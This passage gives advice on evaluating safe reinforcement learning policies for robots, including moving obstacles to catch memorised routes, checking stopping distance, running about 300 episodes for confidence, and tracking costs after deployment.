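For example, a policy might always pass a central disc on the left, with a clearance of 0.1. If the tester moves the disc 0.2 to the left, a policy that has only memorised the route will go through the disc. Moving the disc to the right would be a poor test, because the memorised route would still be safe.

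If the policy takes its own past costs as input, the tester should count first contacts separately from later ones and repeat the test with that input fixed at zero. This distinguishes a policy that avoids obstacles from one that backs away after hitting them. The tester should also measure the robot's stopping distance in the new environment, since a policy or critic trained on a lighter robot or a rougher floor will start braking too late.

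Testers should report task completion alongside every cost figure and run enough episodes to support their safety claims. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of episodes are unsafe, they need about 300 episodes with no unsafe ones among them.

If the agent will keep learning after deployment, the tester should first rehearse the switch in simulation and plot the cost of each episode after the switch. An average over the whole run could hide a jump like CPO's in the button task. The tester could also return the agent to the old task afterwards to check whether it is still safe there.
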